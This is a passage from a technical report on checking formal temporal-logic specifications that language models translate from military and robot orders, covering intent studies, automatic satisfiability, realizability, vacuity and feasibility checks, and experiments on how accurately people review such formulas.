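5. The company commanders gave their own responses, and the battalion commanders judged whether these matched what they had expected.

Sixteen company commanders with two reports each made 32 episodes.

| Outcome | Episodes |
|---|---|
| The battalion commander judged that the response did not match. | 15 |
| The commander saw a match, but the subordinate had misread the situation and matched by coincidence. | 3 |
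| The commander saw a match because the subordinate was "thinking along the right lines", but the decisions differed substantially. | 3 |
| The response matched. | 11 |

The battalion commanders saw a match in 53% of episodes, while the researchers' stricter count was 34%. The company commanders had served under their battalion commanders for between one week and 21 months, and the data showed no link between length of service and matching. The company commanders who matched began by working out where friendly and enemy forces were, and they referred to the intent statement. Those who did not match generally ignored it, and some kept to their assigned mission even after a nearby event had endangered the wider goal. In some cases, the two commanders disagreed about the meaning of a doctrinal term.

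The 34% is a rough figure. Even if the 32 episodes were independent, which they were not, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 20% to 52%. Stewart also objects to the scoring. The battalion commanders compared each response with their own solution, so a different response could count as a failure even if it lay within their intent. If the three "right lines" episodes count as successes, the rate rises to 44%, and some of the 15 rejected responses might have been acceptable too. Stewart distinguishes between intent as a guide to one particular solution and intent as a boundary within which subordinates may choose. A specification works like a boundary, because any plan that satisfies it is acceptable. Validation should therefore check whether the formula draws the boundary in the right place, and a plan that differs from the one the commander had in mind isn't necessarily a sign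 of error.

The 34% is not comparable with translators' accuracy scores, because the officers had to decide what to do once the order no longer fitted the situation, not convert it into another notation. They could also reason about the order's purpose, which a planner that has only a formula cannot do. If the assigned mission is blocked, the planner finds another trace that satisfies the formula or reports that there is none. If the vehicles meet the formula's goals early, they may do anything that its remaining constraints allow, including flying home or pressing on past the objective. A language model could then read the purpose and propose a new formula, but that formula would need validation too.

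The study shows that even a careful order can leave much unsettled. The company commanders had a written intent statement, a week to plan and shared professional training, and their superiors still rejected almost half of their responses. An operator who receives two spoken sentences has much less information to work from.

### The confirmation brief and the backbrief

The US Army and Marine Corps use two briefings to find misunderstandings before an operation. *I Don't Know What I've Said* (Crissman, 2022), a retired major general's article for business leaders, describes these briefings and the intent statement as three linked techniques.

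In a confirmation brief, each subordinate leader explains the order back to the commander right after receiving it. The leader covers the commander's intent as he or she understands it, then the unit's task and purpose, and finally how that task relates to other units' missions. Crissman allows a few minutes per person, at a map or terrain model. Just repeating the order would not reveal a misunderstanding. For example, a leader told to "delay the enemy at the ridge" might think the unit must hold the ridge at all costs, when the commander wants the enemy held up for an hour. Explaining the task and its purpose would reveal the difference. A commander quoted in Marine Corps University's *8-23 Brief Purpose* also uses the brief to find gaps in the plan, so it can help correct the order as well as the leader's understanding of it.

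The backbrief comes later, when the subordinate has a plan and explains how the unit will carry it out. It exposes the choices that the order left open. A leader may understand the purpose and still plan a route across a range where friendly troops are firing. The commander, who never thought to mention the range, sees the route on the map and objects. *Types of Rehearsals*, from an Army newsletter of the early 1990s, also describes a backbrief held before there is a plan. It covers what the commander wants and why, including the implied tasks.

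Neither briefing is enough alone. According to the newsletter, 38% of task forces at the Army's combat training centres used backbriefs as their only rehearsal, and it recommends adding one in which people physically act out the plan. The U.S. Army's *Synchronizing Operations in Time, Space, Purpose* explains that participants in the combined arms rehearsal, who run through the whole plan together, generally do not go over what the earlier briefings covered. A misunderstanding of intent that goes unnoticed in the briefings may therefore get no direct check later. The company commanders in Shattuck and Woods's study had also briefed back their orders, but those orders dealt with the mission as everyone expected it to go, while the situation reports described departures from that.

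A commander can extend a briefing to unexpected events by asking "what if" questions. Orvis and colleagues turned this into a training exercise that fits on a folding card. The commander describes a scenario and changes one detail, and the subordinates say what they would do and why. The researchers included the "why" because commanders they interviewed tended to ask one "what if" after another without discussing whether the answers fitted their intent. In a trial with 166 soldiers in 49 teams, shared interpretation of the commander's intent improved after two hours of using the exercise.

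For uncrewed vehicles, the operator can give the confirmation brief before the translator runs. The aim at this stage is to correct the order; software can restate the formula in plain language once it has been generated. When the operator is also the commander, there is nobody to brief, so the questions have to come from software or a checklist.

### Clarifying questions from software

Missing information is common even in written requirements. *DeepSTL* (2021) examined 130 English requirements from the research literature and classed 41 as ambiguous, meaning that they lacked key information that a reader could not easily infer from context.

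Fang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ClarifySTL*, built a system that questions the user about such gaps before it writes an STL formula. It first looks for three kinds of missing information:

- a time limit, as when "soon" stands in for a number of seconds
- a threshold, as in "speed is high" where the formula needs "speed exceeds 50"
- a logical connection, as in "speed > 50, brake activates", which leaves out the "if" that makes the speed a trigger for the brake.

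To train the detector, the researchers had GPT-4o damage complete requirements in these ways, so they knew what each one lacked. The detector, a small language model, identifies the kind of gap, and GPT-4o writes a question about it. The system adds the answer to the requirement and checks again until it finds no gaps.

The system then looks for ambiguity, such as an "it" that could refer to either of two signals, or "the next 30 seconds" with no clear starting point. When it finds some, it generates several candidate formulas, has a language model put them into ordinary words, and asks the user about how they differ. Generating more than three candidates brought little further improvement.

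Fang and colleagues compared the detectors with other language models and with three computer science students who had received basic training in STL. These are the shares of requirements that each classified correctly on the researchers' own benchmark:

| Who or what looked for the problem | Missing information | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| ClarifySTL | 91.1% | 93.1% |
| Students | 79.3% | 72.0% |
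| Best general language model tested | 67.6% | 54.9% |

The trained detectors had an advantage, because GPT-4o created the test problems the same way as the training examples. The general models are also well behind today's. Even so, the detectors missed about one defective requirement in twelve, and the user gets no question about a missed defect.

Ten people with at least three years of STL experience then answered the system's questions. The researchers report that it clarified 93.8% of defective requirements. Across two benchmarks, its final formulas agreed with the reference formulas on 83% and 85% of sampled traces, compared with 70% and 74% for the best earlier system, which asked no questions. When two participants answered questions about the same requirement, the resulting formulas matched 87% of the time. The participants all knew STL and clarified single benchmark sentences, so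 the results do not show whether someone who doesn't know STL could answer the questions, or how well the questions would draw out a commander's own intent.

An example from the paper shows that good questions do not guarantee a good formula. The requirement is that between 10 and 150 seconds, if signal x1 exceeds 0.2, signal x2 will decrease for the next 30 seconds. The system asks how far x2 should decrease, and the user answers 0.5. It then asks when the 30 seconds begin, and the user answers that they begin when x1 first exceeds 0.2. The final formula, with time windows in square brackets, is

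`F[10,150] (x1 > 0.2) implies G[0,30] (x2 < 0.5)`

Both questions were sensible, but the formula misrepresents the user's answers to both. It requires x2 to be below 0.5, whereas the user wanted it to fall by 0.5. It also starts the 30-second window at the beginning of the run, so if x1 first exceeds 0.2 at 100 seconds, the formula restricts x2 during seconds 0 to 30, long before the trigger. Clarification improved the original sentence, but the translator still made mistakes, so the formula needs to be checked separately.

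Questions of this kind also miss constraints the commander never mentioned. "Reach the far bank within ten minutes" includes a place and a time limit, so a detector that looks for missing numbers and conditions would not trigger a question about a firing range.

### When there is no time to ask

ClarifySTL needed an average of 3.7 rounds of questions per requirement on one benchmark. Fang and colleagues give no timings, but if each round took 15 seconds, one requirement would take almost a minute and an order with ten requirements would take more than nine minutes. Nine minutes is short compared with the weeks of planning in Shattuck and Woods's study, but too long if a threat will arrive in five.

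A question is worth asking if the possible answers lead to different plans and a wrong guess would do more harm than the delay. If there is time for only two questions about the river crossing, the operator should ask about irreversible mistakes, such as entering the airspace over the wrong bank, before asking how high the drones should circle. Meanwhile, the vehicles can start on the tasks that every plausible answer requires.

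Units can also answer recurring questions in advance. The U.S. Army's *An Approach to Rapid Company and Platoon Planning* recommends that units train standard "plays", such as what one platoon does when another meets the enemy, so that orders can be shorter. A drone unit could agree on what its vehicles do when they lose contact or finish early, and attach those rules to every order. The commander would have to know which rules were in force.

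The following questions apply to almost any order, and an operator can ask them without special software:

- What is the task for, and may the vehicles achieve that purpose in another way?
- What starts the task, and what ends it: an event, a time or a new order?
- What should the vehicles do afterwards?
- If the situation that triggered an action passes, should the vehicles go back to what they were doing?
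- What must never happen, even if preventing it means that the task fails?
- Which words need a number, a unit or an exact place on the map?
- Which wishes are only preferences, and which should give way first?
- What should the vehicles do if they cannot complete the task or lose contact?

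## Checks a computer can make without knowing the intent

A program can reject some wrong formulas without any information about the commander's intent. For example, a formula that no course of events could satisfy is useless to any commander. Four checks of this kind should run before a person reviews the specification.

| Check | Question | What the program needs | What a failure usually means |
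|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability | Can any course of events satisfy the formula? | The formula | Parts of the order conflict, or the translator got one of them wrong. |
| Realizability | Can the vehicles satisfy it whatever others do? | The formula, and a list of what the vehicles control | The formula depends on something the enemy, the weather or headquarters must do. |
| Vacuity | Does it hold only because its trigger never occurs? | The formula, and a model or plan | The model lacks the trigger, the formula names the wrong one, or the plan avoids it. |
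| Feasibility | Can these vehicles do it on this map in time? | The formula, the map, and the vehicles' positions and limits | The order asks too much, or a place or number is wrong. |

These checks find formulas that nobody could have meant, but they miss any sensible formula that isn't what this commander meant. For instance, both the W and the G readings of the Line Bravo order pass all four checks if the model includes threats. A failed check shows a fault in the order, the formula or the model, but a person may have to work out which.

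### Satisfiability

A formula is satisfiable if at least one trace makes it true. Suppose a standing rule to keep the vehicles off the road is written as `G (not road)`, and a new order to photograph a culvert from the road is written as `F (road and photo)`. Each formula is satisfiable, but no trace satisfies both.

One way to check whether a formula can be satisfied is to turn it into an automaton, a diagram of states and transitions in which certain endless paths correspond to the traces that satisfy the formula, and search for such a path. If there is one, the checker can return it as an example. If there is none, many checkers return an unsatisfiable core, a small set of parts that conflict even without the rest of the specification. In a specification with 40 rules, the core might contain only two rules about a road.

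Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026), in *LTLGUARD*, combined a satisfiability checker with small language models that an organisation can run on its own computers. Their system, LTLGuard, shows the model similar sentences with their translations, restricts its output to valid LTL, and then checks all the resulting formulas together. The researchers tried it on three requirements: every request must be granted, requests will not be granted, and some request will be made. In LTL these become

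`G (request implies F granted) and G (not granted) and F request`

The checker reported a conflict because the three parts are unsatisfiable together, although any two are compatible. For example, the first two both hold if nobody ever makes a request.

The second requirement was then reworded as "no request shall be granted". The model mistranslated it as `G (not request)`, which conflicts directly with `F request`, so the check exposed a translation error. With "requests are never granted", one version of the system translated each sentence correctly but joined the formulas with "or". The combined formula can be satisfied if any one part is true, so it passes the check even though the requirements conflict. The experiment used only these three requirements and five rewordings of one of them, so it gives no detection rate.

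LTLGuard's accuracy scores come from a separate test of 70 requirements and do not measure how much the satisfiability check helps. The best model's accuracy rose from 68.5% on its own to 78.6% with examples, grammar restrictions and feedback on syntax errors. With the full system, a weaker model produced valid LTL 92.8% of the time but the right formula only 38.5% of the time.

Ambiguity caused some of the remaining errors. For "The system shall eventually reach a safe state", LTLGuard produced `F safe`, which requires the system to reach a safe state at least once. The reference formula was `G F safe`, which requires the system to keep returning to a safe state. Both formulas are satisfiable, so a satisfiability check would accept either one.

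### Realizability

The formula `hold U over`, the mistranslation of the Line Bravo order, is satisfiable. For example, it is true if the vehicles hold for three steps and a threat then crosses the line. But the vehicles cannot guarantee that it will be true, because they cannot force a threat to cross.

A satisfiability checker may choose the value of every proposition, including the threat's moves. A realizability checker may choose only what the vehicles control, here `hold`, and must allow for anything the others do. The formula is realizable if the vehicles have a strategy, a rule for choosing each action from what has happened so far, that makes the formula true in every case. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, include methods that treat such problems as games. For `hold U over`, the vehicles play against the threat:

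1. The game has three states: "waiting" (the vehicles have held and no threat has crossed), "done" (a threat has crossed while they were waiting) and "failed" (the vehicles moved too early).
2. The vehicles win if they reach "done", so the checker starts with a winning set that contains only that state.
3. It adds any state from which the vehicles can force the game into the winning set. "Waiting" does not qualify, because the threat can stay where it is.
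4. No other state qualifies, and the game starts in "waiting", outside the winning set. The formula is unrealizable.

Under `hold W over`, the vehicles also win by waiting forever. They only have to avoid "failed", which they can do by holding, so the formula is realizable.

When a formula fails, the checker can return the opponent's winning strategy. In this example, the strategy is "never cross", which should prompt the operator to ask whether the vehicles may wait indefinitely. A planner that can choose the threat's moves reports success instead, so operators need to know which propositions their planner can choose.

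The check also catches orders that require foresight. Suppose the vehicles must launch a flare exactly one step before a threat crosses and at no other time. Whatever the threat does, some schedule of flares would have been right, but no strategy works because the vehicles cannot know in advance when the threat will cross.

An opponent with unlimited powers would make most missions unrealizable, for example by blocking every road to the aid post. Engineers therefore add assumptions, such as "at least one road stays open", and check whether the vehicles can succeed whenever these are true. The commander should see the assumptions, because the guarantee no longer applies if one of them is false.

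### Vacuity

"Whenever a threat crosses, report" becomes `G (cross implies F report)`. If the model contains roads and vehicles but no threats, the formula holds vacuously, since there is never a crossing to report. `G (cross implies F attack)` holds for the same reason, so the proof provides no evidence that the vehicles will report anything.

A program can check whether a formula containing "implies" passed only because its trigger never occurred. It replaces the part after "implies" with "false" and runs the model checker again. The new formula, `G (cross implies false)`, means that no threat ever crosses. If it also holds, the original passed only for that reason.

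The remedy depends on the cause. If the model has no threats, engineers have to add them. If the translator confused Line Bravo with a line in another valley, they have to correct the formula. The planner can also avoid the trigger. Suppose "when you reach waypoint 3, photograph the depot" becomes `G (w3 implies F photo)`. A vehicle that never goes to waypoint 3 satisfies this formula, so the planner may skip the waypoint if that saves fuel. A vacuity check on the plan would reveal that the specification also needs `F w3`.

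Beer and colleagues at IBM, quoted in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010), reported that "typically 20% of specifications pass vacuously" in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. They added that such passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of its environment. *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, qualifies this, citing studies in which engineers did not consider every vacuity a problem. On a military mission, a rule about ambushes should go unused on most days, so an unused rule is a warning sign only in a model where ambushes can happen.

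The problem persists now that language models write hardware specifications. Krishnamurthy, Chitnis and Prodromakis (2026), in *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification*, test for it by making 20 faulty copies of a hardware design and checking whether the generated specification rejects them. If too many copies pass, a language model uses them to strengthen the specification. The final specifications caught at least 90% of the valid faults in six of seven designs. The exception was a memory controller, at 36.8%, where some faults had no visible effect within the number of steps the proof covered.

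The same idea would work for missions. If someone deletes the report from a plan and the plan still passes, the formula does not require the report in that plan.

A computer can detect some vacuity without any model. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* covers specifications that can be simplified without changing their meaning. Suppose a standing rule is `G (not road)` and a new order, "stay off the road unless headquarters clears you", adds `(not road) W cleared`. The standing rule already implies the new formula, so clearance from headquarters would change nothing. The two formulas together are satisfiable and realizable, but the commander presumably expected clearance to open the road.

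### Physical feasibility on the map

The first three checks can run on an abstract model in which a vehicle gets from one waypoint to the next in a single step. A feasibility check takes account of distances, speeds and obstacles. Choi, Pant and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming*, built a filter that does this for STL formulas written by language models:

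1. A language model translates the order into STL.
2. The filter splits the formula into simpler parts joined by "and".
3. For each part, it works backwards from the goal to find every starting state from which the vehicle could satisfy that part, even under the worst disturbance the model allows, such as wind.
4. If the vehicle's actual starting state is in all of these sets, a planner looks for a route. Otherwise the language model explains to the operator which part is impossible.

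In one test, a simulated school bus had to leave at 8:30, visit three pick-up points and return to its start within 30 minutes. A school zone was off limits until 9:00. The third pick-up point lay outside the zone, but the zone, an obstacle and the edges of the map blocked every route to it.

GPT-4o judged the mission feasible, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 called it challenging but potentially feasible. The filter correctly rejected all three models' formulas. Today's models are much better and might catch the problem, but the filter's calculation does not rely on a language model's judgement.

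Because the filter checks each part of a mission separately, it can pass a mission that is impossible as a whole, a limitation Choi and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a drone might be able to reach either the aid post or the bridge within ten minutes, but not both if they lie in opposite directions. The planner would later fail to find a route.

Splitting the formula can also make it too strict. The filter may replace `(not t1) U g1`, which closes area t1 until the vehicle reaches goal g1, with `G (not t1) and F g1`, which closes t1 for the whole mission. If another goal lies inside t1, the vehicle can no longer complete a mission that was possible under the original formula. The researchers accept this risk partly because simpler formulas speed up planning. In one test, planning a 30-second flight took 41 seconds instead of 286.

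The filter also passed a mistranslation. In the same test, the drone was not to enter t1 before reaching g1. Without time windows, GPT-4o's translation was `G ((not t1) U g1)`. The extra G means that at every step of the mission, the drone must still have a visit to g1 ahead of it and must stay out of t1 until then. The order required only one visit. The drone could satisfy the simplified parts, so the filter approved them.

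### Adding an independent second specification

A second translation of the order could reveal some of the errors that the four checks miss. *As You Wish* (Zuzuárregui and Carpin, 2026) describes a mission planner for farm robots that uses this approach. One copy of Claude Sonnet 4 translates the farmer's order into a plan, and another translates it into an LTL specification without seeing the plan. At the start, the system compares only the number of tasks each copy found, because the researchers noticed that sharing more information biased the models.

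A program then generates example traces from the specification, and GPT-5 judges whether they fit the order. If GPT-5 rejects them, the specification has to be rewritten. If it accepts them, the model checker SPIN tests the plan against the specification, and if the plan fails, it has to be revised. A person can judge the traces instead, but the experiments used GPT-5.

| Type of order | Successful runs | Conflicts detected | Conflicts resolved |
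|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit ("less than 30°C") | 24 of 25 | 6 | 5 |
| Implicit ("low") | 19 of 25 | 10 | 5 |
| From farmers | 20 of 20 | 0 | 0 |

A run counted as successful if the models agreed, the proof succeeded and the plan matched the user's intent. The published results do not separate failures where the system approved a wrong plan from failures where it approved none, although only the first kind would make a robot do the wrong thing.

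Even a perfect agreement score did not guarantee a sensible mission. One farmer asked for a 300-foot row in a field that measured about 285 by 275 feet. The models had the field's dimensions, but the robot would still have driven out of the field. The results list a 300-foot planting mission as successful in all five runs, with no conflicts. A feasibility check against the field boundary would have caught this.

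In *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a single model write both the plan and the STL formulas, so the two were not independent. A program checks them for definite contradictions, such as a robotic arm that starts unloading a truck before the truck has arrived. With GPT-5, this check and the syntax check raised the success rate from 73.6% to 87.9%. The system produced a feasible result in 128 of 140 runs, but only 123 of those fulfilled the original order, so five wrong results passed every automatic check.

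One kind of failure arose when the model repaired a plan. The order was for two trucks to drive in parallel, and in the first plan they collided. After receiving the collision report, the model sometimes had the trucks drive one after the other. The new plan was safe and feasible, but no check detected that the trucks were no longer driving in parallel.

How much a second translator helps depends on how often both make the same mistake. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the standard formula for two models with error rates p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ between their errors:

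`P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))`

If two models are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong 1% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both are wrong 4.2% of the time. Gorbett and colleagues measured that correlation between models from the same family judging true-or-false claims, using classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. The correlation was 0.26 for models from different families, which would give 3.3%. In their data, mixing families barely changed how often both models accepted a false claim. The rate was 8.9% across families and 9.8% or 8.4% within families, depending on the type of classifier. Translators may have different correlations. Even when both translators produce wrong formulas, comparing the formulas would reveal a problem if they differ.

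Comparing the three school-bus formulas would have exposed two mistakes but missed a third. Llama 4 required a fixed order for the pick-ups, which nobody had asked for, and GPT-4o closed a construction zone where work would not start until the next day. Each of these mistakes appeared in only one formula. The third appeared in all three, even though the models came from different companies. The bus was supposed to return after finishing its pick-ups, but each formula required only a visit to the starting point at some step, which could come before the pick-ups.

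Two models are especially likely to agree on a wrong formula when the order is ambiguous. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) points out that a phrase like "while avoiding" can apply to the whole task or only part of it. If both models read "go to the aid post and then the bridge while avoiding the road" as restricting only the second leg, their formulas agree, and a commander who meant both legs gets no warning. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) notes that language models often settle on one interpretation without mentioning the others. Training models to follow instructions may make this worse. In *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026), most models strongly favored a single reading of ambiguous sentences after such training.

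The farm planner detected one ambiguity. An order to "take 2 CO2 readings of two trees next to each other" could mean one reading per tree, two readings per tree, or two readings taken between the trees. GPT-5 rejected the first specification, and Claude wrote another that GPT-5 accepted. This resolved the ambiguity without input from the person who gave the order, the only one who knew which meaning was intended.

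Disagreement between answers is more informative than agreement. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) found that ambiguous programming requirements increased the variation between models and between repeated answers from the same model, so comparing answers can sometimes reveal an ambiguity. Comparing specifications across formal languages can also help. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) describes a programming task for which models wrote specifications in two formal languages. Most specifications within each language agreed, but the two majorities disagreed about whether the program should return "true" or "false" when one input was an empty word. The comparison produced a specific question for the user that another specification in the same language would probably not have raised.

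## How accurately people judge formal specifications

After the automatic checks, a person has to review the formula. In the simplest review, the operator reads it and approves or rejects it. Many researchers recommend temporal logic for robots because people can supposedly understand it. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, looked for evidence of this in papers from 2012 to 2022. They found 25 that called such specifications interpretable or something similar. Three cited relevant social science work, and none had tested the claim on anyone but the authors.

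### Predicting what a specification allows

Siu and his co-authors, who work at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, then ran a test themselves with 62 adults. Most came from a pool of volunteers from the general public, and some from research groups in formal methods, the field that includes temporal logic and model checking. The experiment went as follows:

1. Participants learned the rules of a capture-the-flag game on a grid and the notation of STL, and answered practice questions with feedback.
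2. Each participant then judged 30 cases, drawn at random from a set of 60. A case showed a starting position and an STL specification that the blue team's plans had to satisfy. To win, blue had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red players, who never moved.
3. For each case, participants chose one of three answers: every plan that satisfies the specification wins, some plan that satisfies it loses, or no plan can satisfy it.
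4. They rated their confidence in each answer.

The specifications appeared as symbols, indented English text or a decision tree. They were short, with 17 to 49 symbols each. Participants earned more money for correct answers.

Participants got an average of 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would score 33%. Half of the specifications were valid, meaning that every permitted plan won, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, slightly better than the average participant.

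Participants tended to approve specifications. They judged valid ones correctly more often than not, but when a specification allowed blue to lose, they were wrong more often than right. Both effects were large. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped once they found one winning plan, when they needed to check whether any permitted plan loses. A reader who took the same shortcut would approve the loose waypoint formula, `F (w1 and F (w2 and F w3))`, after seeing that the route 1, 2, 3 satisfies it. They would think of the route 2, 1, 2, 3, which the formula also permits, only if they were looking for a route that breaks the intended order.

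The format made no significant difference to accuracy, although participants preferred the English text. That text replaced each symbol with words but kept the formula's structure. Readers no longer had to remember what G meant, but they still had to work out what the whole specification allowed. A freer paraphrase might help more, but the experiment did not include one.

Participants who were more familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher (rank correlation 0.28). The 13 who counted as familiar were very confident in their answers, but not significantly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. With only 13 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, but its results don't justify releasing a specification because an expert feels sure about it. The other 49 participants were more confident when they were right, but the difference was too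 small to be useful.

### Making reviewers draw examples first

*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from the same laboratory, tested whether people judge specifications better if they have to work through examples. In a similar game, blue had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one space of a red player. Each of the 55 participants judged ten specifications as either "valid" or "invalid".

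One group only judged the specifications. A second group first had to draw routes that satisfied the specification, either three winning routes to call it valid or one losing route to call it invalid. A third group did the same, but a program rejected any route that broke the specification.

| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Judged only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew routes | 66% | 36 minutes |
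| Drew routes, with a program checking them | 67% | 40 minutes |

These figures leave out eight people who gave up and four who thought aloud for a separate analysis. Drawing routes doubled the time and brought no significant gain in accuracy, but each group had only about 15 people. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference between the third group and the first runs from −6 to +16 percentage points, so drawing and checking routes might help a fair amount or not at all.

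Overall accuracy was 65%, compared with 45% in the first study, but guessing would score 50% here and 33% there. The tendency to approve did not reappear, as accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid specifications. This may be because the choice of answers was simpler, or because the instructions made people think about how blue could lose. The result is a reason not to assume that approval bias is the same in every kind of review.

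The routes people drew show how a careful review can fail. In the second group, 34% of the routes broke the specification they were supposed to satisfy, so many people had misunderstood it. But when a specification was invalid, people who gave the wrong answer were more likely to have drawn routes that satisfied it. They understood the formula well enough to find permitted routes that won, and they took these as evidence that every permitted route would win, which three examples cannot establish. A single permitted route that lost would have shown that the specification was invalid.

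One participant did the task by imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and wanted to be caught. Operators can check a mission the same way, by looking for the worst behavior the formula allows. Under `hold W over`, the vehicles could wait for one enemy scout to cross Line Bravo and then drive home, leaving the line unguarded for the rest of the day.

### Common misreadings of LTL

Some errors get through because the reviewer misunderstands the logic. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studies such mistakes. The research began after two of the team attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker's introduction to LTL contained an error that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed, although the audience had some knowledge of LTL.

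In one study, people did three kinds of task: they judged whether one trace satisfied a formula, translated a formula into English, and wrote a formula for an English sentence. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, a later study by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, repeated these tasks with other groups. Some of these groups worked on both ordinary LTL and a version for finite traces.

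The table shows the share of wrong answers. The first three rows come from the 2022 study, and their figures for judging a trace are calculated from its counts of misreadings.

| Group | Judging one trace | Reading a formula | Writing a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 students in a logic course | 12% | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who had met LTL before | 3% | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students in a later year of the course | 14% | 24% | 47% |
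| 22 students in a course on self-programming agents | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| 18 students in the next year of that course | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| 24 respondents from a research symposium on the finite version | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| 31 beginners who had only a textbook | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| 24 students in the same beginners' course, after a lecture | 20% | 39% | 63% |

The groups answered different sets of questions, and the symposium respondents were short of time, so the rows can be compared only roughly. Within every row, people made the fewest mistakes when judging a single trace and the most when writing a formula. Researchers misread roughly one formula in six, even though the formulas were short and described things like a panel with three coloured lights.

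A few misreadings account for many of the mistakes. The examples below adapt them to military orders. The last formula uses another LTL operator, X, which means "at the next step".

| Formula | What people take it to mean | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| `hold U over` | Hold unless a threat crosses, which may never happen. | Hold until a threat crosses, which must happen at some step. |
| `silent U bank` | Keep radio silence up to the bank and then break it. | Keep radio silence up to the bank. Afterwards, either is allowed. |
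| `radar implies (not valley)` | Stay out of the valley whenever the radar is on. | Stay out of the valley at the first step if the radar is on then. |
| `F (photo and X (G (not photo)))` | Take exactly one photograph. | Take at least one photograph and stop at some point. |

The first misreading, treating U as W, was especially common when people translated formulas into English. Half of the 57 students made this mistake, as did nine of the 11 later students and two of the researchers. The third, leaving out G, was the most common error when people wrote formulas.

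The fourth mistake is to assume that `F` picks out the *first* time something happens. In the later study, 14 people, including some from the research symposium, made this mistake when writing a formula for "Red is on exactly once". Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper. The assumption makes the loose waypoint formula look right, because a reader who thinks that `F w2` refers to the first visit to waypoint 2 will not consider an earlier one.

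These misreadings are dangerous in a review because they can hide a translator's mistake. Suppose the translator turns the Line Bravo order into `hold U over`. An operator who believes that U allows a quiet day will read the formula carefully, conclude that it matches the order, and approve it. Rereading the formula or adding a second reviewer with the same belief won't catch the mistake.

Training can target the common misreadings because they are few and well documented. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated tutor built for this purpose. A unit could also give people a short test on the formulas in the table before letting them approve specifications.

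### Approving what a language model wrote

Unlike the studies so far, *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people review the output of a language model. The participants were 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers. Each programmer saw ten short functions. Every function came with a description of what it should do and an assertion, a line of code that checks whether the function's result is acceptable. Language models had written the assertions, and about half were wrong. The programmers had to say which were correct.

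Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the wrong ones. Their confidence averaged about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, regardless of whether the assertion was correct or whether they had judged it correctly. The gap in accuracy was widest for a function that finds the elements two lists have in common, where 92% of those who saw the correct assertion recognised it as correct, but only 10% of those who saw the wrong one recognised it as wrong. Programming experience did not predict accuracy.

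Programmers who approved a wrong assertion were also quicker, taking 97 seconds on average, compared with 123 seconds for those who caught the error. An operator under time pressure is likely to cut short the part of the review that finds errors.

The wrong assertions in this experiment were too strict, and each would have rejected some correct result. In the capture-the-flag study, most of the specifications that people wrongly approved were too loose and permitted plans that lose. People tended to approve both kinds. A mission specification that is too strict would rule out a sensible plan, while one that is too loose would permit a harmful one.

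Most of the assertions came with a comment explaining them in plain English. Comments did not improve people's judgments overall, even when the comments were accurate. When a comment left out one of the assertion's conditions, accuracy was 54%, compared with 63% without any comment, while average confidence rose from 3.99 to 4.25. The drop in accuracy was statistically significant only in comparison with accurate comments, but it is worrying that incomplete comments made people more confident without making them more accurate.

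Kaufman and colleagues offer two explanations for the tendency to approve. People may trust suggestions from AI too readily, which psychologists call automation bias, or it may be harder to find a fault in a logical statement than to confirm that it is sound. The experiment cannot separate the two, because all the assertions came from language models. The capture-the-flag players also leaned towards approval without any AI advice, so the difficulty of finding faults may be enough to produce the effect, and trust in the translator could add to it.

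None of these studies recruited military operators, so we can't tell from them how often an operator would approve a wrong formula. Operators know more about missions than a volunteer knows about a new game, and they have more to lose from a mistake. But they also get used to their tools. If a translator is right 97.2% of the time, as the best model was on the mine-rover commands, an operator sees a wrong formula about once in 36 orders. After 35 correct formulas in a row, it takes discipline to check the next one carefully. The participants in these experiments saw wrong specifications about half the time, which should have kept them more alert.

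### Reasons to expect better from operators

Most participants in the two STL studies had little or no training in formal logic. In the second study, only seven rated their familiarity with formal methods above 3 out of 5. Participants also had a harder task than many operators will have, because judging a capture-the-flag specification requires foreseeing every plan it permits. An operator who compares a formula with an order may only need to notice that the formula leaves out the main road mentioned in the order.

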